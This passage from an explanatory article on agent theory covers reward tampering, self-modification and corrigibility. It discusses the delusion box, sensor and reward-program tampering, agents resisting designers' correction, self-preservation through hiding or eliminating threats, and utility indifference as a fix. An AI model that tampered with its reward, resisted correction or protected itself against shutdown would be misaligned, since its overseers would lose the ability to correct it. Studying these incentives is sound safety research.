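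### Would an advanced agent find a way to do it?

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has learnt about the box. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find out for itself how its reward reaches it and then take control of the process.

In one thought experiment, a device displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the display and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by covering the display with a piece of paper with 1 written on it.

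The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. When it plans under uncertainty, it understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It doesn't start with a large bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. There is a way to test the two hypotheses against each other, and the test is cheap whichever of them is true.
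5. If we can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four give the agent a reason to run the test and learn from it. The other two concern whether it could then secure its reward against people who wanted to stop it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

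Testing the paper trick can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail, because a failed test loses little reward. Suppose the agent has 100 cycles left and earns 0.5 in each. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the trick works, which would give it a reward of 1 in every cycle. If the trick fails, it loses one cycle's reward and goes back to earning 0.5. Its expected total reward is 50 if it never tries and 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 49.5 = 54.55 if it tries once. The test is worthwhile whenever the probability of success is above 1/101, or about 1%. This threshold is far below the 50% in the table because the agent can give up after one failure.

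With $n$ cycles left, the threshold in this example is $1/(n+1)$. It rises to 1/2 when one cycle is left, so a short horizon can remove the incentive to experiment. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne list short-sighted agents among the designs that might avoid their conclusion, because the fourth assumption may not hold for such agents. The second assumption could fail for a sufficiently pessimistic agent, which might refuse an unfamiliar experiment even when the expected benefit is high.

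The third assumption depends on what the agent has experienced. Cohen accepts that it might fail for an agent that has only played chess. To such an agent, a world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler than one containing a computer, a simulated chessboard and a memory cell that stores the reward. If the more complicated hypothesis needs 20 more bits, the universal prior gives it about a millionth of the weight. In the example above, the test would then be worthwhile only if about a million or more cycles were left. An agent that works in the physical world already has to model things like computers and cameras, so the extra complexity should be smaller.

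*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the assumptions as mild. It also points out that reinforcement-learning theory places the source of reward outside the agent's environment, but the computer that stores a real, general-purpose agent's rewards is inside it.

Critics mainly dispute whether advanced agents will try to maximise reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that, in general, reinforcement-learning agents don't. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the resulting agent may care about something other than reward. One critic of Cohen's argument gives the example of a monk who can predict that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, but refuses them because he doesn't want to become someone who pursues them.

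A note added to *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2023 limits the essay's claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment to plan with. The claim is still disputed for other methods. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad that range is.

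Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its early rewards in each game to work out what produces reward, and then do more of it. Cohen thinks an agent that learnt this strategy would find it effective elsewhere too. The example shows that an agent can need hypotheses about where reward comes from. It is less clear that the agent would go on to investigate the hardware that delivers the reward, particularly if it had come to value winning the games.

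None of this affects AIXI, which chooses actions by their expected reward. The dispute is about whether trained agents will resemble AIXI in this respect. A commenter on Cohen's work questioned whether, even if they do, a catastrophe follows from the six assumptions alone; intervening in the provision of reward doesn't by itself entail killing anyone.

### Is using the box inconsistent?

A reward-seeker that uses the box is still pursuing its own goal, because its goal is a high total of received rewards and the box provides that. The agent's utility function assigns high utility to the plan before the agent programs the box and to the result afterwards. The agent has no reason to abandon the plan halfway through, so using the box doesn't make it dynamically inconsistent.

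It doesn't give the agent a reason to replace its decision rule either. Suppose the agent is certain that the box works, has 100 cycles left and expects 0.5 per cycle without it. Its present rule leads it to use the box and collect 100. If someone offered to replace this rule with one that never used the box, the agent would expect only 50 from the new rule and refuse. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would use the box too. This is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is better by its own utility function. Such proofs can't protect the inner environment if the utility function doesn't depend on it.

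The agent may still be reflectively inconsistent for a reason unrelated to whether it corrupts its inputs. Like the shopkeeper with the thieves, it might do better if others knew that it followed a different rule.

Comparisons with addiction can obscure the difference. Hibbard says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him. Like Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill, this is a reason to avoid a change of values. It doesn't apply to the reward-seeker, because its utility function is the same before and after it uses the box.

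The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine is a closer comparison. It would give us the most pleasant delusions possible while making us useless to the real world. Everitt and Hutter say that a reward-maximiser would enter the machine, while an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not. Both choices are consistent because the agents have different goals.

The conflict is between the agent and its designer. Everitt and Hutter make this precise by distinguishing the inner reward, which a judge gives after looking at the actual state of the world, from the observed reward, which reaches the agent. Suppose that if their chess player played honestly, it would win 60% of its games and lose the rest. It could instead set its sensor to always report 1 and then lose every game.

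| Choice | Average inner reward | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Play honestly | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fix the sensor and lose | −1 | 1 |

The designer wants a high inner reward and so prefers honest play, but the agent maximises the observed reward and so prefers to fix the sensor at 1. Before the agent could reach the sensor, the two rewards were always equal, so the designer could train the agent without noticing which one it maximised. Once the sensor is fixed, the designer can't correct the agent by punishing it, because a reward of −1 from the judge will reach the agent as 1.

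## Would the agent change its own utility function?

An agent that fixes its sensor at 1 changes the input to its utility function but not the function itself. It could instead rewrite the function so that every input scores 1. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it values the future.

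### Actions that change the agent

To model self-modification, Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts:

$$a_k = (\check a_k,\ \pi_{k+1}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad a_k = (\check a_k,\ u_{k+1})$$

The agent's action has two parts. The world action $\check a_k$ goes to the environment, and the other part selects the policy $\pi_{k+1}$, or the utility function $u_{k+1}$, that the agent will have in the next cycle. If the agent selects a utility function, its next policy is optimal for that function. To stay unchanged, the agent selects its current policy or utility function.

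The initial policy therefore chooses only the first action. The policy that it selects chooses the second action, and so on.

A policy is a single rule that covers every possible history, so ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A chess program that drops an opening after losing with it three times may have been following one rule throughout. But a robot that plugs itself into a terminal and patches its code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer both modify themselves, because they end up with a different rule.

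The model exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make almost any modification in any cycle. Everitt and colleagues do this deliberately, because if an agent with all these opportunities declines to use them, an agent with fewer should decline too. The only limit is that the agent can't choose some policies. A policy's outputs include choices of policy, so there are always more policies than choices. But Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists and that we can always add one to the agent's choices.

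Another assumption is *modification-independence*, meaning that the agent's beliefs and utility functions depend on the world actions and the percepts, but not on which modifications the agent made. The utility function therefore can't penalise self-modification as such, and the environment can respond only to what the agent does, not to its program. Adding a penalty as a safeguard would also discourage useful changes, such as a rewrite that lets the agent make the same decisions in less time.

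### Three ways to value the future

Let $t$ be the present cycle and $k$ the cycle the agent is thinking about. Let $h$ be the history before cycle $k$, and $h' = h a_k e_k$ the history after it. A check mark, as in $\check h'$, means that we have deleted the modifications from the record. The three value functions are

$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{k+1}(\check h') + \gamma\,V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\,\big] \quad\text{(hedonistic)}$$

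$$Q^{\text{ig},\pi}_t(h a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t(\check h') + \gamma\,V^{\text{ig},\pi}_t(h')\,\big] \quad\text{(ignorant)}$$

$$Q^{\text{re}}_t(h a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t(\check h') + \gamma\,V^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}_t(h')\,\big] \quad\text{(realistic)}$$

In each case $V$ is the $Q$-value of the action that the policy in its superscript would take. The formulas differ in two places.

One difference between the agents is which utility function they use to score each cycle. The hedonistic agent scores cycle $k$ with $u_{k+1}$, the function it will have by then, while the ignorant and realistic agents use $u_t$, their current function.

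The other is the policy that the agent expects to follow in later cycles. The realistic agent uses $\pi_{k+1}$ here, the policy it has just selected. The ignorant agent uses $\pi$, so it calculates as if it will keep following its present policy whatever it selects. The hedonistic formula also uses $\pi$, but replacing it with the selected policy would not change the results below.

The two-move game from the discussion of Heinisch's essay illustrates the effects of these differences. In that game, a program edits the agent's utility function between the moves.

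| Sequence | Present utility | Utility after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | −1 |
| AB | −1 | 10 |
| BA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 1 | 1 |

The edited function determines the second move, whichever agent we started with. It favours B whether the first move was A or B, by 10 to −1 after A and by 1 to 0 after B.

The ignorant agent assumes that it will still have its current utility function at the second move. It plans AA, expects a utility of 10, and sends A. With its utility function changed, it then sends B, and the result is worth −1 under its original function.

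The realistic agent foresees that the second move will be B in any case, so it opens with B and gets 1.

The hedonistic agent scores the outcome by the edited function. It sends A, then B, and counts 10. It behaves exactly like the ignorant agent, but only the hedonistic agent intended this result.

The realistic agent would give up as much as 9 units of utility to stop the edit, the difference between 10 and 1. The ignorant agent would give up nothing, since it expects 10 with or without the edit. The hedonistic agent would also give up nothing, since it counts 10 in both cases. If the edit raised the utility of AB to 11, the hedonistic agent would give up as much as 1 unit to make sure the edit went ahead.

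### Heinisch's agents

Heinisch's 2012 essay had already described two of the three types. Her Agent 1 is the ignorant type, since it optimises for its current utility function and acts as if it will keep that function. Her Agent 2 is the hedonistic type, since it scores each cycle by the utility function it will have in that cycle.

Agent 3 scores everything by the utility function it will have at its horizon. Like Agent 2, it judges the future by a future function, but the two can behave differently. Suppose an agent knows that its utility function will give every outcome the maximum value from the next cycle on. Heinisch points out that Agent 2 would still try to do well in the present cycle, whereas Agent 3 would have no reason to prefer any action, and its choice would depend on how its implementation breaks ties.

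Heinisch rejected Agent 1 as dynamically inconsistent because it prepares for opportunities that it predictably won't take. She rejected Agent 3 because it would adopt an easily satisfied utility function whenever it could. That left Agent 2, and she invited readers to find its flaws. A commenter replied that Agent 2 would also steer itself towards "big, easy utility functions". Heinisch's analysis supports this, since Agent 2 accepts an offer of permanent maximal utility (the Simpleton Gambit) if the immediate loss is small enough.

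The fourth agent, the realistic agent, was proposed in the comments. It uses its present utility function to score the future but knows that it may choose its later actions using a different one. The proposal describes it as a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, that play a game against each other. In the two-move game, the agents that move first and second have different payoffs, and the first does best to predict the second's reply.

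Commenters also disagreed somewhat about whether an agent like AIXI could make that prediction. One doubted it because AIXI's formula doesn't represent the agent as part of the environment. A computable approximation might eventually learn a rough model of itself, depending on how it approximates AIXI.

### Which agents modify themselves?

Everitt and colleagues prove one theorem about each type of agent. They measure performance by the *initial* utility function, $u_1$, which they assume is what the designers wanted.

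**Theorem 14** is about the hedonistic agent. Let $u'$ be the utility function that always returns 1. Then no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that selects $u'$ in every cycle, whatever world actions it takes. The proof is short, because utility never exceeds 1 in any cycle and this policy gets 1 in all of them:

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total is 10. If the chess player could earn an average reward of 0.5 per cycle by playing well, honest play would be worth 5, while typing the command would be worth 10 even if the player then lost every game. A hedonistic agent that already expected a reward of 1 in every cycle would gain nothing from the command. The theorem therefore implies only that a hedonistic agent can never do better by refraining from self-modification, not that every such agent must modify itself.

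What the agent would do afterwards is less clear. Everitt and colleagues worry that it might care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, and that it might be hard to stop. They also mention a milder possibility, in which it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

Theorem 15 is about the ignorant agent. If all the available policies disregard the record of past modifications, two policies that differ only in which modification they make in one cycle have the same ignorant value. The agent calculates this value using its present policy for all later cycles, so its choice of successor does not affect the result.

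The agent is therefore indifferent between preserving its program and ruining it, so a small advantage can lead it to ruin the program. Suppose a rover can collect ten samples on one route or nine on another, but the first route begins with a rock that will smash its computer. A rover that doesn't know its policy depends on the computer expects that policy to keep collecting samples on either route, so it takes the first and collects none.

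AIXI's formula belongs to this type, since no action in it can change the rule that chooses later actions. But "ignorant" describes the value function, not necessarily the agent's knowledge. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could model self-modification accurately and still choose its actions with the ignorant formula.

**Theorem 16** is about the realistic agent. If the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic value function, then in every cycle $t$ and for every history $h$ of earlier cycles that the agent actually reaches,

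$$Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

The left side is the value of the successor's actions, and the right side is the value of the actions the original policy would have taken. Both use the initial utility function, indicated by the subscript 1. So the agent may change its program many times, but by its original standard it never acts worse than it would have without the changes.

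The proof goes cycle by cycle. Suppose the policy in charge chooses optimally and is considering a successor with one flaw: after a percept of probability 0.01, it makes a move worth 1 less than the best one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, selecting this successor lowers expected value by 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009. The agent could avoid this loss by selecting the original policy, so selecting the flawed successor would not be optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so any flaw that could show up in the next cycle lowers expected value. The successor must therefore choose optimally in that cycle, and the same argument applies to whatever it selects.

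The theorem covers only histories that the agent reaches. A successor could be programmed to resign after opening with its rook's pawn, and this flaw would not affect its play as long as it never opens that way.

Two qualifications matter more for real machines. Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because its value function is the expected utility under its initial utility function, including the effects of self-modification. The theorem also shows that the agent's optimal policies are safe even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and how. An agent that had to learn this by experiment could make a disastrous modification while learning.

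### Hibbard's proof and the horizon

Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent also chooses an action together with its next policy. His Proposition 4 states that the optimal policy always selects itself, given three assumptions:

- The discount factor is constant.
- The environment can neither read nor change the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

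The proof is by contradiction. If switching to a policy $\pi'$ were strictly better than staying with the optimal policy $\pi^*$, then $\pi'$ would do strictly better than $\pi^*$ after at least one possible observation. But $\pi^*$ by definition picks the best available combination of action and next policy after every history, so no policy can do better.

The third assumption makes Hibbard's statement weaker than Theorem 16. Hibbard defends the assumption by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no improvement. But the assumption settles every tie in advance, and ties are where the ignorant agent goes wrong. An ignorant agent never sees a strict improvement in a self-modification alone, so under this assumption it wouldn't modify itself either, and Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents too, as Everitt and colleagues point out. The statement shows that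 *some* optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, while Theorem 16 shows that *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent is harmless by the agent's own standard, which is more useful to a designer who can't control how the agent breaks ties.

Hibbard's result covers the discount factor as well as the utility function, but not the agent's beliefs. An agent can't use its present beliefs to predict that different beliefs would be more accurate. It has to compare the different beliefs with its past observations, which the learning rule already does.

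A constant discount factor is a substantial assumption for AIXI, because some versions look ahead to a horizon that moves as the agent ages. A commenter on Heinisch's essay observes that in each cycle such an agent assumes it will keep its present horizon, although its horizon will change in the next cycle. For example, an agent that looks only two cycles ahead might be offered a prize worth 1/2 after one cycle of waiting, 2/3 after two, 3/4 after three and so on. In every cycle it plans to wait once more and then collect the prize, so it never collects it. Its utility function hasn't changed, but its later selves don't carry out its plans. If it could foresee this, it would have a reason to fix its horizon, so an agent whose utility function is protected may still want to change itself.

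### Scoring the future with the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to agents whose reward comes from a program that they could alter. Let $S_k$ be the state of the environment in cycle $k$, and $\Theta_k$ the reward program's settings in that cycle. A standard agent in cycle $t$ maximises the first of these sums, and a *current-reward-function* agent maximises the second:

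$$\sum_{k=t+1}^{m} R(S_k;\,\Theta_k) \qquad\qquad \sum_{k=t+1}^{m} R(S_k;\,\Theta_t)$$

The two agents' definitions differ only in the subscript of $\Theta$. The standard agent scores outcomes by what the program will output after any changes, so it has a reason to change the program. The other agent applies the present program to the states it predicts, so the future program's output doesn't affect its score. The paper credits this solution to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines.

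The *observation-utility agent*, which Dewey introduced in *Learning What to Value* and Abram Demski later discussed, rests on a similar distinction. We can imagine the utility function as a module inside the machine. One kind of agent predicts what number the module will show and tries to make it large, which gives it a reason to tamper with the module. An observation-utility agent predicts what it will observe under each plan, feeds the prediction into its current module, and compares the results. It uses the current module even to score a plan to replace that module.

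An agent that scores outcomes by its present utility function may or may not take into account how its later selves will change. The reward-tampering paper calls agents that do so "TI-considering" (TI stands for time-inconsistency) and says they were formerly called realistic. "TI-ignoring" agents choose as if their present function will control all their future actions, so they correspond to the ignorant type.

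The paper compares them in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want a reward of +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. The program starts out rewarding rocks instead, but a user will correct it if the agent walks over the user's square. The agent can also flip either setting itself by standing on another square. If there are one diamond and two rocks, the agents behave as follows:

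- The standard agent sets both rewards to +1, collects everything and gets 3 per cycle.
- The realistic agent leaves the settings alone, avoids the user so that nobody else changes them, and collects the two rocks.
- The ignorant agent doesn't touch the settings or make a detour around the user. The user corrects the program, and the agent goes on to collect the diamond.

The outcome is the reverse of the rover example. Here the ignorant agent does what its designers want, because it has no reason to avoid being corrected.

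The paper also divides modification-independence into three conditions. The reward function must be *private*, meaning it doesn't directly affect the environment, *uninformative*, meaning the agent can't learn from it what the environment will do, and *state-based*, meaning it scores the state of the environment rather than its own future settings. Under all three conditions, a realistic agent's only possible reason to influence its future reward function is to preserve it. An ignorant agent has no reason to influence it at all, even if the reward function is informative.

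Each condition can fail. If other agents can inspect the reward function, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, a realistic agent may make the change to see the reaction.

### Keeping the goal and corrupting the reward

A reward-seeker could still corrupt its percepts. Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote to the chess example that their result shows the agent won't change its utility function, but doesn't rule out the agent changing the chess program to give high rewards for lost games.

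Suppose that the agent's utility function is "the reward received", that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that honest play earns an average of 0.5. If the agent set its utility function to 1, suppose it would stop trying and earn nothing. The realistic and hedonistic agents value their options like this:

| Option | Realistic value | Hedonistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Play honestly | 5 | 5 |
| Change the utility function and lose every game | 0 | 10 |
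| Change the chess program so that it always pays 1 | 10 | 10 |

The realistic agent refuses the second option and takes the third because it wants as much reward as possible, and under the second its successor would stop collecting rewards. In taking the third option, it makes the same choice as the reward-seeker that uses the delusion box.

Goal preservation can even make the corruption last longer. Once the agent has fixed its reward at 1, it needs a successor that will keep it there. A successor that wanted to win at chess might restore the original program, so the agent has a reason not to adopt that goal.

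Current-reward-function optimisation has the same limit if the reward function gets its information through sensors. An agent that counts diamonds with a camera might leave the counting program alone and put a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens. The reward-tampering paper treats this as a separate problem that needs its own solution. An observation-utility agent is no better protected, because a present module that gives images of diamonds a high score will also give a high score to a plan for faking those images.

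### Resistance to correction

If the designers chose the wrong initial utility function, a realistic agent will resist when they try to correct it. In the two-move game, suppose the designers realise that they want AB, not AA, and try to edit the utility function to match. The agent would give up as much as 9 units of utility to stop them.

Even if the agent can't stop the designers from correcting it, anticipating the correction makes the outcome worse. The agent opens with B, the corrected agent follows with B, and the outcome is worth 1 by the corrected function. If the agent hadn't foreseen the correction, it would have opened with A, and the designers would have got AB, worth 10. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general difficulty that an agent's existing values affect how willingly it learns new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. A realistic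 agent may also turn off parts of its own design that lower its expected utility, such as random exploration or a procedure for learning new values.

An ignorant agent would give the designers their 10, because it sends A first and then B once corrected. This is the reason to consider building one on purpose. The reward-tampering paper presents a trade-off between a realistic agent, which protects its reward function from accidents, and an ignorant one, which lets its user change it. The paper also cites analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a learning algorithm that values an action by what the agent actually does next, are naturally realistic. Q-learning, which assumes that the best action will follow, may be naturally ignorant.

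Another approach is to keep the agent's foresight but change its utility function so that it loses nothing by being corrected. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose overseers hold a detonator. An ordinary AI that planned to defect would first seize the detonator, but one that was indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to.

Armstrong's method requires an event $X$ with two outcomes, for example a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives if the result is 1. Group together all the possible worlds $\omega$ that share the same history up to $X$. In each group, let $U(E_1)$ be the expected utility of the worlds in which $X = 1$, and $U(E_0)$ that of the worlds in which $X = 0$. The new utility function $v$ equals the old function $u$, except where $X = 1$:

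$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

This subtracts the utility the agent expects after one outcome and adds the utility it would have expected after the other. The two outcomes then have the same expected utility, and Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before $X$ don't depend on the probability of either.

The method also works in the two-move game. Let $X = 1$ mean that the edit happens, and let $p$ be its probability. Opening with A yields 10 without the edit and −1 with it, so A is worth $10 - 11p$. B is worth 1 in both cases. An ordinary realistic agent therefore opens with B if $p$ is above 9/11, or about 0.82. The indifferent agent adds 11 to the utility of the edited outcome after A, which raises it to 10, and adds nothing after B.

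| Probability of the edit | A, ordinary utility | A, with indifference | B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

At a probability of 0.5, the ordinary agent would give up as much as 5.5 to rule out the edit, and the indifferent agent would give up nothing. The indifferent agent always opens with A, and if the edit happens, the designers get AB.

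The designers need access to the old utility function, but they don't have to understand it. This is the method's main attraction, since they could apply it to an agent whose goals were too complicated to check. They do have to choose the event in advance, and the method only removes the agent's objection to that event, without giving it a reason to help. If the editing mechanism broke and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.01, the agent would leave it broken.

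If the agent became certain before the event that $X$ would be 1, the formula would divide zero by zero, because it uses the expected utility of worlds that would then have zero probability. Armstrong therefore prefers a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't push to certainty, to an event such as a human decision. Someone also has to sort the possible worlds into groups. Armstrong thinks the AI would do this much better than people, but that leaving it to an AI that is redesigning itself could be dangerous.

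He expects an indifferent agent to choose indifferent successors as long as indifference brings no disadvantage, but he says that this isn't guaranteed. Another agent might threaten to blow up any AI with a utility function of this kind, and the AI would then have a reason to get rid of that function. Or the AI might keep the correction for $X$ and raise the utility of defecting in worlds where $X$ never happens. It might also build a second agent with the old utility function and no correction, since being indifferent to the edit gives it no reason to want other agents to be indifferent.

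## When would the agent prefer a successor unlike itself?

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents rules out successors that act worse by the agent's present utility function, but allows different ones that are equally good. The theorem doesn't apply when something in the environment can read the agent's program, or when the agent's standard refers to the agent itself, as "the rewards I receive" and "the next three cycles" do. In these cases, the best successor may not be a copy. If so, the agent has a reason to replace its decision rule and is not reflectively consistent, but it may or may not preserve its goal.

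### The Simpleton Gambit

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies agents patterned on AIXI in environments that can read but not write to the agent's program. The paper introduces the Simpleton Gambit, which Heinisch calls a Faustian deal. In it, someone offers the agent the maximum reward forever if it turns itself into a simpleton, a program that always does the same thing.

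With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that expects a reward of 0.6 per cycle values its future at 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Accepting the offer is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a reward-seeker accepts. If the change takes one cycle without reward, accepting is still worth 9. A more short-sighted agent might then refuse, because with a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.2 and accepting is worth only 1. When the change takes one unrewarded cycle, the agent accepts if its discount factor is greater than the reward it expects per cycle.

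Goal preservation holds here only in the weak sense that the simpleton collects more reward than the agent would have. The simpleton has no goal and couldn't pursue one, so if the other side stopped providing reward, the simpleton would do nothing about it.

The agent therefore has to be fairly sure the offer is genuine before it accepts. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* points out, an agent that accepts by mistake may end up with very little, because it can no longer act. Suppose the simpleton would earn nothing if the offer were false. Accepting is then worth 10 times the probability that the offer is genuine, and the agent should accept only if this probability is above 60%. The agent that covered its reward display with a piece of paper needed only about a 1% chance that the trick would work, because it could remove the paper if the trick failed.

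In the version above, the agent is offered reward in return, whereas in Heinisch's version it is offered a new utility function that gives every outcome the maximum value. A hedonistic agent accepts either offer, but a realistic reward-seeker accepts only the reward, just as the chess player would change the chess program but not its own utility function.

An agent whose utility requires competent action would refuse even the first version. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 in each cycle in which it writes a correct proof of a theorem it hasn't proved before. If it succeeds in 60% of cycles, staying as it is has a value of 6. As a simpleton, it would write the same thing in every cycle and could prove at most one new theorem, so accepting has a value of at most 1.

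The proof-writer's utility function is history-based, since it depends on the agent's actions. This makes the proof-writer harder to bribe than an agent whose utility depends only on its percepts. Anyone who controls the input channel can send the percept-based agent the sequence it values most, whatever program is receiving it, but they can't send the proof-writer its own actions.

### Protecting the program

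The reward-seeker gives up its program when doing so brings more reward, but it can also have a strong reason to protect it, as Ring and Orseau argue in the second half of their paper on the delusion box. They let the environment write to the agent's program as well as read it. The program is stored in the inner environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside runs whatever program is there. The agent's action now includes the program it wants to have next, and its percept includes the program it actually has.

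For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in each cycle in which it still has its original program and 0 otherwise. Their Statement 6 says that an optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like this agent, under three conditions:

- The only possible programs are the reward-seeker and a simpleton that always takes the same action and always sets the box to output 0.
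- The agent can rewrite its reward without losing any of the information that comes from the inner environment.
- The agent already knows the true environment.

While the reward-seeker has its original program, it sets the box to output a reward of 1. Once it has become the simpleton, it gets 0. Its reward is therefore 1 in exactly the cycles in which the survival agent's utility is 1. The two agents also have the same horizon, so the same actions are best for both.

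To estimate how much protection is worth to the reward-seeker, suppose the box gives a reward of 1 per cycle, the discount factor is 0.9, and after each cycle there is a 1% chance that something permanently turns the agent into the simpleton. The agent's future is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.17. If a guard could cut the risk to 0.1%, its future would be worth about 9.91. The agent would therefore give up to about 0.74 in reward for the guard, which is most of one cycle's reward.

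The first condition is very restrictive. If we add a third program that also does the same thing in every cycle but sets the box to output 1, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by becoming it. The reward-seeker would prefer this program if it could run on a chip that nobody can rewrite. The survival agent would refuse, because its utility is 0 under any program but the original. A reward-seeker therefore has a reason to protect its supply of reward, but it protects its program only when the supply depends on it. Goal preservation holds in both cases, but the reward-seeker is reflectively consistent only if no other program would keep the reward coming more reliably.

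Even the survival agent might give up its program temporarily. If it could avoid permanent deletion by letting someone delete it for one cycle and then restore it, it would lose a utility of 1 for that cycle but gain the utility of all the cycles that followed.

This kind of caution can stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one cycle whenever the agent takes action 0. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

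The prediction-seeker can't see threats against its program while it uses the box, but it makes prediction errors if it looks at the outside world to protect itself. The goal-seeker may first look for a safe place to use the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeker protects its program too, because a simpleton couldn't choose informative actions. It doesn't become a survival agent, though, because staying intelligent isn't enough for learning.

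### How does the agent value death?

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider an agent that, unlike a simpleton, receives no more percepts and so never acts again. They interpret the probability missing from the universal prior as the probability of death, and prove that a reward-maximiser treats death exactly like a state that gives 0 reward forever.

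The choice of reward scale then determines whether the agent avoids death. Suppose the agent that expects 0.6 per cycle has an action that would kill it immediately. It avoids that action, because staying alive is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and death is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying alive worth −0.4 × 10 = −4, but death is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself.

This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally changes the value of each option by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. Here it changes the value of every option except death. If the designers include an explicit death state and subtract 1 from its reward as well, death is worth −10 and the agent again prefers to live.

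Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of continuing to improve itself, and nobody would have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger its destruction. They admit that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk and that it would be difficult to design a relatively safe way for it to die.

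The delusion box creates a further problem for this proposal. If the highest possible reward is 0, an agent that uses the box to fix its reward at 0 does as well as a dead one and has no reason to kill itself. The designers would have to make sure the box could only deliver rewards below 0.

A suicidal agent prefers having no successor to having one. This is consistent with its goal, because any successor would collect negative rewards and the goal does not require any agent to remain to pursue it.

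A learning agent may also misjudge its chance of dying. Suppose AIXI initially considers two environments equally likely. They produce the same percepts, but one has a 10% chance of killing the agent in each cycle and the other is safe. If the agent is still alive after 20 cycles, the odds of the dangerous environment have fallen to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 to 1. The agent now gives the dangerous environment a probability of about 11% and estimates its chance of dying in the next cycle at about 1%. If the dangerous environment is the real one, the actual chance is still 10%.

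Martin and colleagues prove in general that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to 0 along the history it actually experiences. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk, because the only evidence that could correct it is its own death.

AIXI can become certain that it will live forever and still believe that some actions would kill it. If it stands at the edge of a cliff and never jumps, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe, so it can go on believing that a jump would be fatal.

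An agent can't learn from permanently losing its program, so a learning reward-seeker may protect its program less carefully than an agent that knows the true risk. The result on death therefore gives a reason to doubt what Ring and Orseau expected, that a learning reward-seeker would, in the limit, behave like the optimal one that knows its environment.

### Which inputs are "my inputs"?

In these models, a single stream of percepts continues no matter which program is in charge. But a physical machine could build a successor with its own reward wire, and "maximise my rewards" would then be ambiguous.

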